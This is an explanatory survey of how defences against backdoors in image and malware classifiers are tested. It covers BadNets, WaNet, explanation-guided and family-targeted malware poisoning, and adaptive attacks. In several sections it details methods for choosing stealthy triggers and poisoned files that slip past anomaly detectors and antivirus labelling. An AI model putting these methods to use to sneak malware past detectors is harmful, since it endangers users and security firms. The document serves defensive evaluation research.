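# How defences against backdoors in image and malware classifiers are evaluated

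## What a backdoor is and where a defence can act

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Modern image and malware classifiers mostly learn their rules from labelled examples, so anyone who can tamper with the examples or the training can give the model hidden behaviour, called a backdoor (or "trojan"). A backdoored model answers normally until an input carries a trigger, a pattern or set of feature values that the attacker chose beforehand, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early and much-cited example, a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to software, where the attacker wants malware to pass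 as harmless.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, collected 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. In their own re-runs, they found that the measured effect of a defence varies a good deal with the test set-up.

### Two requirements and one loss

Gu and colleagues describe a user who outsources the training of a model to a party they don't fully trust. The user tests the finished model on held-out data, which the trainer has never had, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some threshold. An attacker acting as the trainer therefore needs a model that is accurate enough on clean inputs, those without a trigger, to pass this test. The model's output on triggered inputs must also differ from that of an honestly trained model, and in a targeted attack it must be a specific label the attacker chose.

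Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, put both requirements into a single training problem. Training adjusts a model's parameters so as to shrink a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers move away from the desired ones. For a backdoored model the quantity to minimise is

E[ L(f(x), y) ] + E[ L(f(φ(x)), τ(y)) ]

Here f is the model, x an input, y its true label, L the loss and E an average over the training data. The function φ adds the trigger to an input, and τ replaces the true label with the attacker's. The first term is small when the model classifies clean inputs correctly, and the second is small when it gives triggered inputs the attacker's label. In malware detection, τ always returns "harmless".

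Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label.

An experiment in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates how well one model can meet both requirements. An ordinary model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, correctly classified 81.4% of clean pictures and 77.8% of pictures with the trigger. A model with a BadNets backdoor correctly classified 81.2% of clean pictures but only 10.1% of those with the trigger, about the same as random guessing. A buyer who compared the two models only on clean pictures would have no reason to reject the backdoored one. These figures are best cases for the attacker, picked from 50 training runs.

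An attacker who runs the training can minimise both terms directly. Many attackers can only add examples, called poisoned samples, to a training set that someone else will use. The poisoning rate is the fraction M/N, where M is the number of poisoned samples and N is the size of the whole training set. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also changes the labels of the poisoned samples to the target. The victim's ordinary training loss then splits into the two terms above, with the second weighted by the poisoning rate.

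In a clean-label attack the poisoned samples keep their correct labels, so no training example shows the trigger overriding the true class. The attacker has to rely on the model over-generalising from "harmless files with this trigger are harmless" to "any file with this trigger is harmless".

### A patch on a photograph

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. The classifier takes these 3,072 numbers as input and assigns the image to a class such as cat, ship or truck.

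In the patch attack from *CEPA* (2024), the attacker chooses a random patch of 3 by 3 pixels, a fixed position for it in the 1,024-pixel pictures, and a target class, such as "ship". The attacker stamps the patch on 100 training pictures from each of the nine other classes and relabels all 900 as ships, a poisoning rate of 1.8% in a training set of 50,000. Training then runs as usual. The network still learns to recognise cats from thousands of unaltered pictures. The 900 poisoned pictures share little except the patch and the label "ship", so the patch is by far the easiest way to predict their label. At run time, the network classifies a photograph of a cat correctly, but classifies it as a ship if the patch is added in the same position.

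Experimenters choose the rate, and it varies widely. *BaDExpert* (2023) uses a patch of the same size in the bottom right corner at a rate of 0.3%, which would be 150 CIFAR-10 pictures. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, covers rates from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 pictures.

### A marked Windows program

Attacks on malware classifiers differ because of where security firms get their training data. Severi and colleagues describe firms acquiring files in bulk from platforms that accept submissions from anyone and label each file by running a pool of antivirus engines on it. An attacker can submit any file but cannot control the label it receives, which almost forces them to use a clean-label attack.

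The attacker sets a few properties of harmless programs to fixed values and submits the altered files to antivirus engines, which correctly label them harmless. A firm buys the files and trains its classifier on them, and the classifier learns to associate that combination of values with harmless software. Months later, the attacker gives a piece of malware the same combination before releasing it, and the classifier lets it through. Rechecking every label in the training set would have revealed no mistake, because the only wrong label is the one the classifier gives the malware.

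Severi and colleagues tried this on a standard set of 600,000 labelled Windows files, with 6,000 poisoned files (1%) and a trigger of only eight features. The classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, then recognised on average less than 3% of the triggered malware, counting only malware that an unpoisoned model had caught. Its accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1% on average. This attacker could alter any feature, which is more freedom than a real one has.

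### From files to numbers

A program has no fixed grid of pixels, so somebody must decide how to turn it into a list of numbers. The lists a classifier can receive make up its feature space. The real files, or for a camera the real scenes, make up the problem space. The gap between the two spaces matters a great deal for software but can be modest for pictures, where the sticker on the stop sign is a problem-space trigger and the patch in the CIFAR-10 file is its feature-space counterpart.

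Anderson and Roth (2018) published EMBER, the dataset that most work on Windows malware backdoors builds on. It represents each file as 2,351 numbers, which can be computed without running the program. Of these, 256 record how often each possible byte value occurs. Others give the file's size, fields from its header, properties of its sections, or statistics about its readable text. Lists of names vary in length, since one program may import ten library functions and another a thousand. EMBER therefore uses feature hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns every name to one of a set number of bins (1,024 for imported functions) and the classifier receives the contents of the bins. Later papers often give 2,381 features because the second version of the dataset added a group on the file's data directories (*Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files*, 2022).

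In feature space, an attacker can overwrite any feature value. In problem space, they need a program that still runs and has the intended feature values, and the hashed features are almost impossible to control. Severi and colleagues discarded all the hashed features, which left 35, and then removed those that depend on one another, which left 17. Restricting the trigger to these 17 features weakened the attack somewhat, but raising the poisoning rate to 2% made it about as effective as the unrestricted attack at 1%.

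EMBER tilts research towards feature-space experiments, the easier setting, because they need only the data it provides. It contains features and file fingerprints but no files, largely because copyright prevents the sharing of harmless programs. Recent work still often uses only feature space. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, limited their triggers to features that an attacker could plausibly edit (17 in EMBER's second version and 19 in the 64-bit Windows part of its successor, EMBER2024), but did not alter any programs.

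Android studies commonly describe an app in the Drebin format, a long list of yes-or-no features. A feature is 1 if the app contains a certain item, such as a permission or a call to a system function, and 0 if it does not. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, kept the 10,000 most useful features, of which an average app has about 50 set to 1. A trigger in this format is a list m of features to switch on:

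x* = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, so every feature named in m becomes 1 and the rest stay as they were. To do the same to a real app, Yang and colleagues transplant working pieces of code from harmless apps. Each piece usually also adds features they didn't want, so the actual trigger is m plus these side effects, which can weaken the attack or make it easier to spot.

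### The three datasets

| Dataset | Size | Class balance | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures | Ten equal classes | Paid students weeded out wrong results of image searches; the makers checked every label |
| EMBER (first version) | 900,000 training and 200,000 test files | Training: 300,000 malicious, 300,000 harmless, 300,000 unlabelled. Test: 100,000 malicious, 100,000 harmless | Harmless: no antivirus engine objects. Malicious: more than 40 engines object |
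| AndroZoo sample of Yang and colleagues | 149,534 apps, 67% for training | 134,759 harmless, 14,775 malicious | Harmless: no engine objects. Malicious: at least four object |

The CIFAR-10 counts come from Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. The Android apps come from AndroZoo, a research collection that lists more than 27 million apps. The sample covers January 2015 to October 2016 because later malware in the collection lacked information about its family, the group of related programs it belongs to.

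People labelled the images, while the software labels came from other malware detectors through VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on each file. AndroZoo's *Lists of APKs* explains that the dataset records how many engines flagged each app, and researchers choose the threshold for calling an app malicious. Yang and colleagues dropped apps flagged by one, two or three engines. EMBER leaves a much wider gap, labelling only files flagged by no engines or by more than 40, and its creators, Anderson and Roth, call it a relatively "easy" dataset. Neither Yang and colleagues' dataset nor EMBER labels the files on which engines disagree, which are presumably the hardest for a working detector to classify.

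The meaning of clean accuracy depends on class balance. On the AndroZoo sample, a classifier that labelled every app harmless would be right 90.1% of the time but catch no malware. For this reason, Yang and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Nguyen and colleagues report plain accuracy on the same sample, about 98.5% for their backdoored models before repair. That accuracy is less impressive than it would be on EMBER, where labelling every file harmless would be right only 50% of the time.

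The datasets also differ in whether the test data is newer than the training data. EMBER's test files date from the last two months of 2017, after its training files, which resembles what a deployed detector has to classify. Yang and colleagues split their apps at random so that changes in software over time would not affect the result.

### Where a defence can act

Abad and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before, during or after training, and separately by whether they work offline or on live inputs. Nguyen and colleagues treat run time as a separate stage. Combined, the two schemes give four points at which a defender can act: before training, during training, after training and at run time.

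Before training, the defender has only the data and tries to identify and remove suspicious samples. During training, the defender controls the whole procedure and can change it so that a small group of odd examples has less influence on the resulting model. After training, the defender has a finished model and may have to decide whether it contains a backdoor, or repair it by altering its parameters, ideally without losing clean accuracy. At run time, the model stays as it is, and the defence checks each input on arrival or tries to clean it. Speed matters at this stage, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that such checks cause delay and false alarms.

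The harm a false alarm does depends on where the defence acts. Throwing out one harmless file from a training set of 600,000 does almost no damage. Rejecting a clean model wastes a purchase or a training run. Blocking a harmless program at run time leaves a customer unable to work, so security firms watch this kind of error closely. Two defences with the same false-positive rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm if one judges training samples and the other judges run-time inputs.

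The stages at which a defender can act depend on who the defender is. A security firm that trains on collected files usually trains in-house, so it can screen samples and change the training procedure. However, Severi and colleagues estimate that training requires tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, far too many for analysts to inspect. Rechecking the labels also would not help against a clean-label attack.

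The buyer of a finished model has its parameters but often not its training data. Testing the model on held-out examples is little help, because attackers build backdoored models to pass that test. Retraining the model for a new task may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs to Swedish ones, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Post-training defences are meant for this buyer, but they commonly need a small amount of trustworthy data. Nguyen and colleagues say that 1% of the training set is enough for their defence, which on EMBER would still be 6,000 labelled files.

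The operator of a running service may have even less access, perhaps only the ability to send inputs to somebody else's model and read its outputs. But the operator sees the traffic, so if an attack takes place, a run-time check can examine the triggered input.

Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed act after training and 33% during it, while defences that act before training, or that combine stages, are rare. Abad and colleagues think this neglects the stages where a defence could do most. That criticism is fair for a firm that trains its own classifier, but a buyer can only act after training. The buyer's problem is also the hardest of the three in one respect, because the buyer may have to find the backdoor without having seen a poisoned sample or a triggered input.

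## Which attacks a defence should be tested against

A defence's detection rate can depend heavily on the attack, so testing against only one attack can be misleading. Utomo and colleagues ran Isolation Forest, a standard method for picking out unusual data points, on malware training sets with a poisoning rate of 1%. They kept the trigger's features fixed and varied only the values that the attacker wrote into them. When the attacker used rare values, the method found every poisoned sample. When the attacker used values that occur together in real harmless files, it found between 0% and 2.6% of them.

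### Image attacks and the traces they leave

Papers on image defences tend to reuse a small set of attacks, which differ in what they leave behind for a defender to find.

BadNets, the patch attack from Gu and colleagues, gives a defender the most to detect. On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough to act as a trigger. For all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit, at least 99.9% of triggered pictures received the target label. In a traffic-sign classifier, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger sticker was present. They then multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 and retrained the classifier for Swedish signs again. The change reduced accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs fell only from 74.9% to 68.3%, so those neurons evidently carry the backdoor.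 A defender can therefore look for a small region that determines the label regardless of the rest of the picture, or for neurons that are inactive on clean pictures.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the Blended attack, which mixes a faint copy of a pattern into the photograph, so the trigger is not confined to a small region. The paper also assumes a weaker attacker than Gu and colleagues do, one who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add samples. In a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training pictures, around 50 poisoned samples, a poisoning rate below 0.01%, produced an ASR above 90%. The poisoned samples still carry the wrong name, so anyone who compared the faces with the labels could notice them.

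WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image very slightly, always in the same way, and uses the bend as the trigger instead of adding anything to the picture. Nguyen and Tran explained to 40 people how each attack works, then showed them a mix of original and altered traffic signs. The participants misjudged whether a picture had been altered for 28% of the WaNet set, where guessing would have given 50%. For patches, overlays and two other triggers, they misjudged at most 7.7%.

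Fooling detection software was harder. A network trained in the usual way on warped pictures learned small pixel-level side effects of the warp instead of the warp itself. Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for the smallest pattern able to push every picture into one class, detected these models. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise" mode to the training, which used pictures with other, random warps and their correct labels. This forced the network to learn the exact warp, and Neural Cleanse no longer flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the model had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate of 99.55%.

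Nguyen and Tran assume that a WaNet attacker runs the whole training procedure, which makes WaNet a good test for a defence that inspects purchased models. It is less like the threat to a firm that trains in-house on collected data. Nguyen and Tran gave 10% of the training pictures the trigger and another 20% a random warp, and an attacker would have little chance of altering almost a third of such a firm's training set.

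The patch, overlay and warp attacks normally change the labels of the poisoned images. SIG, which Barni and colleagues published in 2019, is a clean-label attack that lays wavy stripes over pictures of the target class. The stripes are easy to see, and Nguyen and Tran's participants misjudged only 2.6% of the SIG set. Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023, uses a fainter trigger that the attacker optimises for the target class. Abbasi and colleagues describe clean-label attacks that need only limited knowledge of the target class and often succeed when a very small share of the training data is poisoned.

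A defence should be tested against clean-label attacks as well as dirty-label ones, because a strong clean-label attack no longer requires optimisation, which takes computing time and access to data. According to *Checkerboard* (2026), earlier clean-label attacks that did not use optimisation were much weaker at low poisoning rates. The trigger in *Checkerboard* comes from a fixed formula and needs no data, yet it outperformed earlier clean-label attacks that keep the change to the image within a set limit.

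### Why software needs attacks of its own

Altering a program's bytes may stop it from starting, whereas adding a patch to a picture still leaves a usable picture. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that edits Windows files while trying to preserve what they do, and ran the edited files in a sandbox, a sealed environment for observing suspect programs. The tool could not alter every file, mostly because some were already larger than the file size that the trigger required. Only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still worked as malware. The harmless programs all kept their harmless label.

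Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, had better results with a trigger that did not inflate files to a set size. Of their 100 altered malware files, 81 still behaved maliciously in the sandbox, compared with 89 before the alteration. All 200 of their altered Android apps worked in an emulator. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, used a program to check the structure of 1,000 altered Windows files for each version of their attack, but ran none of them. They argue that their edits preserve behaviour by design. Severi and colleagues' tool was also meant to preserve behaviour but broke about a third of the malware, so a structural check is weak evidence that an attack would work outside the laboratory.

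Even without feature hashing, an attacker could not simply turn chosen feature values back into a file, because many features change together. Adding a writable section to a Windows program also raises its total number of sections. On Android, Yang and colleagues found transplantable code for only 2,171 of their 10,000 features. Collecting that code took 144 hours on an ordinary server, but an attacker can reuse it in any number of later attacks.

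The antivirus engines that label the files limit what an attacker can do. The attack by Xin and colleagues makes harmless files resemble malware to the classifier, which could easily lead the engines to flag them too. Xin and colleagues submitted 100 poisoned files from each version of the attack to VirusTotal, and five or more engines flagged only 1% of them. When the same resemblance came from content taken from real malware, five or more engines flagged 97%. Most of those files would have entered a training set labelled as malware, which would have defeated the attack. Severi and colleagues also scanned their altered harmless files with two commercial antivirus products, and no label changed.

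### Triggers that stand out and triggers that blend in

The explanation-guided attack of Severi and colleagues is named after SHAP, a method that splits a classifier's decision into contributions from individual features. The attacker uses these contributions to find the features the classifier relies on most, and builds the trigger from them. The attack has two forms, and a defence's results against them differ greatly.

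In the independent form, the attacker chooses each feature's value separately, favouring values that are rare or only weakly associated with either class. The resulting trigger strongly influences the classifier, but after three or four features no real file has the same combination. In the combined form, the attacker chooses each value to fit those already chosen, and hundreds or thousands of real harmless files share the finished trigger.

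Severi and colleagues compared the independent and combined forms on EMBER, using the 17 features that they could edit in real files and a poisoning rate of 1%. With the better independent version, about 44% of triggered malware evaded the ensemble of decision trees, but Isolation Forest found all 6,000 poisoned files. With the combined form, only 17% evaded the ensemble, but Isolation Forest found just 204 of the 6,000. The success rate was 97% when the attacker could change any feature, so a defence paper that allows this is testing an unrealistically strong attack.

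The attack also worked on other file types. Severi and colleagues used a trigger of 30 features on Contagio, a set of 10,000 PDF files. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, about 79% of triggered malware got past the classifier. On Drebin, a set of about 129,000 Android apps, 57% got past at a rate of 2%. They restricted the Android trigger to entries in the file where an app lists its permissions and hardware needs, because adding a line there doesn't break the app.

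In those experiments, the stealthy form seems to lose too much effectiveness to be worth using. Later work recovers much of that effectiveness by choosing the poisoned files more carefully. Utomo and colleagues used a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, which poisons the harmless files that most resemble malware. On EMBER, this raised the ASR of the combined form from 47% to 87%, and Isolation Forest found none of the poisoned samples. On the newer EMBER2024 data, the ASR rose from 7% to 72%, and Isolation Forest found 2.6% of the poisoned samples. These are feature-space results, but they suggest that testing a defence against the weak stealthy attack of 2021 is no longer sufficient.

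### Sparse features and manufactured poison

Tian and colleagues explain why such a choice of files matters. Malware features are often sparse: real files leave most of the possible values unused. Most Windows programs have only a few writable sections, for example, but a file can have dozens. If a trigger lies in one of these nearly empty regions, the classifier can learn to label every file there harmless without losing accuracy elsewhere. It is more likely to learn this if the poisoned files look unlike other harmless software, because the trigger is then the best clue to their label.

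With both conditions in place, the attack needs very few poisoned files. On EMBER, Tian and colleagues altered 30 harmless files, 0.01% of the harmless training files and 0.005% of all labelled training files. With a four-feature trigger, a neural network detected only 0.2% of triggered malware. On a dataset of 275,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2020, 100 poisoned apps and a four-feature trigger reduced detection to 7.5%. When they used only features that an attacker could edit in real files, and assumed the attacker had no access to the victim's training data, larger triggers still reduced detection to below 0.1% on both datasets. The attack was much weaker when they prepared it on a neural network and used it against decision trees.

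They also found that adding more poisoned files can make a backdoor less effective. The attack's success rate fell as they added large numbers of typical harmless files carrying the trigger, because the classifier could already recognise those files as harmless without it. Thirty well-chosen files may therefore be a harder test than 6,000 random ones, so the poisoning rate is a poor measure of a test's difficulty.

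Xin and colleagues make unusual harmless files instead of searching for them. They target classifiers that read a file's raw bytes, and their attacker can query the classifier for its scores before its next update. The attacker adds bytes to a harmless file, without changing how the program runs, until the classifier scores the file as suspicious, and then adds the trigger. The file is still labelled harmless when the classifier is updated, and learning to associate the trigger with harmless files is an easy way to fit that label.

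Xin and colleagues tested this on 40,000 Windows files. Against MalConv, a widely studied network for raw bytes, a trigger alone had a mean ASR of 5% at a poisoning rate of 1%. Two versions of the new attack reached 73% and 65%, with large differences between training runs. Against a more recent variant of MalConv, the mean rose only from 10% to 14%. But when they combined their method with a stronger trigger from earlier work, the ASR on that variant rose from 65% to over 99%. A defender who had tested only the simple trigger might have wrongly concluded that the variant was resistant.

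### A backdoor for one malware family

All these malware attacks aim to protect any malicious file that carries the trigger. Yang and colleagues point out that a malware author has little reason to protect other people's malware, and that a backdoor that does so has a larger effect on the model. Their attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, protects only one malware family. Files in a family tend to share features because the same people wrote them, and the attacker computes a trigger that works only in combination with those features.

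To find the trigger, the attacker trains a local copy of the classifier and alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the copy. The attacker minimises a four-part loss that increases when triggered files from the protected family are still classified as malicious, triggered malware from other families as harmless, or triggered harmless apps as malicious, and when the trigger uses many features. The attacker then adds the trigger to a few randomly chosen harmless apps, whose labels stay correct.

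Yang and colleagues tested backdoors meant to protect a single malware family, using ten families in their AndroZoo sample and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 100 apps. Depending on the family, 74% to 98% of its triggered files evaded detection. So did 9% to 66% of other triggered malware, so for some families the backdoor was only loosely selective. It was least selective for families that closely resemble other malware. The classifier's score on clean apps hardly changed.

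The attack still worked on real apps. When Yang and colleagues tested three families in problem space, 93%, 79% and 92% of the protected files evaded detection. Success rates were at least 88% even when the defender had already trained on two thirds of the family's unaltered files with the correct label. The attacker's data mattered more, and when the attacker had access to only 10% of the training set, the success rate for one of the three families dropped to 49%.

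Many detectors look for a trigger that works on nearly every input, but a family-targeted backdoor has no such trigger. An ASR averaged over all triggered malware can also mislead, because it can be low even when the classifier misses almost all triggered samples from one family.

| | Image classifiers | Malware classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of trigger | A patch, faint overlay, stripes or slight warp | A combination of feature values, or bytes that do not affect how the file runs |
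| Control of labels | The attacker sets them in BadNets, Blended and usually WaNet, but not in SIG or Narcissus | Usually none, because antivirus engines set them |
| Validity constraint | Almost any change leaves a valid picture, but people may notice it | The file must run and keep its behaviour, and poisoned files must still pass as harmless |
| Target | Any class the attacker picks | "Harmless", for all malware or for one family |

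### The case for an attacker who knows the defence

Even a well-chosen list of known attacks leaves out the adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and designs a backdoor to get around it. Many security researchers think a defence's score means little until the defence has been tested against such an attacker, though some steps in their argument are stronger than others.

Every defence relies on some difference between backdoored and ordinary behaviour. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. STRIP, which mixes an input with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same, relies on the trigger surviving the mixture. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean data, relies on the backdoor being in those neurons. A backdoored model doesn't need any of these properties to classify clean inputs correctly and give the attacker's chosen output when the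 trigger is present.

An attacker can find out what the defence relies on. Researchers publish their methods, often with code, and anyone can buy a security product and try files against it. This is the least certain part of the argument, because an outsider may have no way of knowing how a particular firm screens its training data. But an attacker often doesn't need those details. Jigsaw Puzzle reduces the backdoor's footprint in general, and Yang and colleagues found that it got past four quite different detectors.

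The attacker must then be able to remove the telltale property without losing too much accuracy or attack success. There is good evidence that this is possible, though the size of the loss varies. The noise mode in WaNet kept Neural Cleanse from detecting the backdoor, with almost no loss of either. Severi and colleagues' combined trigger at first reduced the number of successful attacks by more than half, but a better choice of poisoned files recovered many of them.

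Finally, the defender has to commit first. A published method or an installed product stays the same for some time, while the attacker can wait, study it and then choose an attack. If all this holds, testing a defence against attacks that existed before it measures how well it handles attackers who don't know about it. It will probably do worse against an informed attacker, and the earlier score can't be used to estimate how much worse.

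Tian and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their own defence, which removes the sparse regions by merging rare feature values with more common ones. They assumed an attacker who knows about the merging and prepares the poison on data processed in the same way. On EMBER, this attacker could still get more than half of the triggered malware through, but needed over 2,000 poisoned files to do it. Without the defence, 30 had been enough for near-total success. Clean accuracy stayed above 99%. On Android the improvement was modest. Results like these are more useful than a verdict of "broken" or "safe", because a defender can use them to estimate how many poisoned files an attacker would need.

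The main objection to such tests is that they take a lot of work and are never complete. Someone has to invent a new attack for each defence, and running it can take a lot of computing. Yang and colleagues trained 4,608 models to build one detector and another 512 to test it on an ordinary backdoor. Attackers can also respond to each new defence. For example, Yang and colleagues consider a defence that scans for a backdoor in one malware family after another, and note that an attacker could split a family into smaller groups with a separate backdoor for each. They left experiments on such exchanges to future work.

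Even a careful adaptive test may depend on luck. When Tian and colleagues merged values more aggressively, their defence did worse against the informed attacker, apparently because the attacker's choice of files happened to suit the victim's training data better. An attack may also fail only because the person who designed it lacked skill or patience. That person often designed the defence too, and so has little to gain from breaking it.

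Passing a test against adaptive attacks doesn't prove that a defence is secure, but passing one against fixed attacks proves even less, because those tests are just as incomplete and much easier to pass. An adaptive attack that succeeds shows that the defence doesn't work, at least against an attacker with that knowledge and budget. A failed attack is modest evidence for the defence, and it counts for more if the paper states what the attacker knew, how many samples the attacker could poison and how much effort went into the attack. Some real attackers will reuse old methods, so a defence that stops only those can still be worth having, as long as nobody claims it does more.

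A sensible minimum for an image defence would be a patch, an overlay, a warp and a clean-label attack, since each removes a clue that another leaves. A malware defence should be tested against triggers that stand out, triggers that blend in, selectively poisoned files and a family-targeted backdoor, and the tests should run at least some of the altered programs. Evaluations in both domains should also include an attack aimed at whatever the defence relies on, and report what the attacker needed to succeed.

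## Attack success rate and why unpoisoned models can score high

Almost every published result on backdoors includes an attack success rate. For a set S of test inputs, it is

ASR = (number of inputs x in S for which f(φ(x)) = t) / (number of inputs in S)

Here f is the model, φ adds the trigger and t is the label the attacker wants. Researchers differ in which inputs they include in S and how φ adds the trigger, and these choices can change the result by ten percentage points or more.

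### What the fraction counts

Suppose the target label on CIFAR-10 is "ship" and the trigger has no effect. If S is the whole test set, a good classifier labels most of the 1,000 real ships as ships, so the ASR is about 10%. If S excludes the ships, the ASR of a classifier with 94% accuracy is probably below 1%. Excluding the target class is clearly better. The problem rarely comes up with malware, because S normally contains only malicious files and the target label is "harmless".

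Some researchers report accuracy on triggered inputs instead. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added the trigger to every picture in their validation set and measured the model's accuracy. For one dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, it was 10.67%, compared with 86.23% on clean pictures. Most of the triggered pictures classified correctly were probably from the target class, for which the attacker's label is correct. Accuracy would therefore stay at about 10% even if the backdoor always worked. This measure also does not show whether the wrong answers were the ones the attacker wanted.

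Malware detectors miss some malware even without a trigger. The unpoisoned AndroZoo classifier of Nguyen and colleagues missed about 11% of all malware, so an ASR over all malware would be about 11% even if the trigger had no effect. Yang and colleagues, like Severi and colleagues, avoid this by counting only samples that a clean model classifies correctly. This filter still keeps files that a clean model catches in their original form but misses once they carry the trigger, so an unpoisoned model can still have a high ASR.

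The ASR also depends on how φ adds the trigger. When Yang and colleagues overwrote feature values, their backdoors for the Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect families had success rates of 98%, 93% and 95%, compared with 93%, 79% and 92% in problem space. Leadbolt's rate fell the most, probably because its trigger shrank from 18 features to six when Yang and colleagues could use only features they had code for. A feature-space ASR also counts files that would no longer run, which are useless to the attacker even if they get past the classifier.

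### The same trigger on a clean model

An ASR of 99% shows that triggered inputs receive the attacker's label, but poisoning may not be the reason. To find out, an experimenter can train a second model in the same way without the poisoned samples and apply the same trigger to its inputs. The resulting ASR is the clean-model baseline, and the effect of the poisoning is the excess over it:

excess = ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model

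Khaddaj and colleagues describe a backdoor's effectiveness in nearly the same way, as g(p) − g(0). Here g(k) is a model's average output on triggered inputs when k training samples carry the trigger, and p is the number the attacker planted. The output measures how strongly the model favours a label, not a share of inputs. They assume g(0) is small, because otherwise they would regard the model as already compromised.

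That assumption fails in one of Nguyen and colleagues' two main experiments. They used the combined form of the explanation-guided attack on EMBER, and Jigsaw Puzzle on AndroZoo to protect the Kuguo family. The table gives the attacks' success rates and the excess in percentage points.

| Poisoning rate | EMBER: ASR | EMBER: excess | AndroZoo: ASR | AndroZoo: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean-model baseline) | 70.19% | – | 0.01% | – |
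| 0.5% | 97.72% | 27.53 | 82.91% | 82.90 |
| 1% | 98.93% | 28.74 | 99.90% | 99.89 |
| 2% | 99.55% | 29.36 | 99.45% | 99.44 |
| 5% | 99.67% | 29.48 | 99.72% | 99.71 |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the two attacks have almost identical success rates, 99.67% and 99.72%. Yet on EMBER, the trigger gets seven in ten malicious files past an unpoisoned model. Without the trigger, the same model misses only about 1.2% of malware, so the trigger accounts for nearly all of those evasions. Elsewhere in the paper, Nguyen and colleagues give the clean model's attack success rate as "up to 90%", perhaps from a different run. If it were 90%, the poisoned model's rate would be less than ten points higher.

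The difference comes from how the attacker designs each trigger. The explanation-guided trigger uses values that already push an ordinary model towards "harmless", so it also works on a clean model, which has learned much the same associations. The local copy used for Jigsaw Puzzle is itself poisoned, and the loss does not reward triggers that work without poisoning.

The excess on EMBER looks small partly because a baseline of 70.19% leaves only 29.81 points to gain. Poisoning at a rate of 0.5% gained 27.53 of those points, or 92%. Poisoning the training data is therefore still useful to an attacker who needs near-certain success, but unnecessary for one who accepts a 70% chance per file.

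The baseline also changes what ASR to expect from a successful defence. A defence that undid every effect of the poisoning and altered nothing else would lower the ASR from over 99% to almost zero on AndroZoo, but only to about 70% on EMBER. A reader who didn't know the EMBER baseline would probably call that a failure. A result well below 70% on EMBER, such as the 15% to 18% that Nguyen and colleagues reached with their own repair method, means that the defence has both removed the backdoor and made the model resistant to a trigger that works on clean models. That resistance is useful, but it could come from a general shift towards calling files malicious, so the reader needs to check how many harmless files the repaired model now flags.

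A low baseline is evidence only about the trigger the experimenter tested. The 0.01% baseline on AndroZoo shows that one trigger, designed for a poisoned model, fails on a clean one. Someone who searched the clean model for weaknesses might find a different trigger that works.

### Searching clean models for triggers

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for triggers in 56 models downloaded from the internet, most of them image classifiers. They found 315 that worked, at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. One standard image classifier assigned 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures to the same wrong class when a patch covered 0.9% of each picture. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%.

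Tao and colleagues call these weaknesses natural backdoors. By their definition, a model has a backdoor if it is accurate on clean inputs and some fixed transformation makes it assign a chosen label to most inputs of a class, without changing what a person would see in them. In terms of the two-part loss for a backdoored model, the definition requires only that both parts are small, regardless of how the model came to behave this way. They adjusted the trigger to fit an unchanged model, instead of changing the model to fit a trigger as an attacker who poisons the data does.

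The search for natural backdoors closely resembles an older attack, the universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single small change to the pixels that makes a trained model misclassify almost any picture. Tao and colleagues point out that such a perturbation has no particular target label and must be too faint for people to notice. A natural backdoor has a target label and may be plainly visible. Neither attack involves tampering with the model, so a patch optimised against a clean model could reasonably be called either.

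The strength of natural triggers relative to planted ones depends on the models and on the limits of the search. The most careful comparison comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which teams built detectors to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model.

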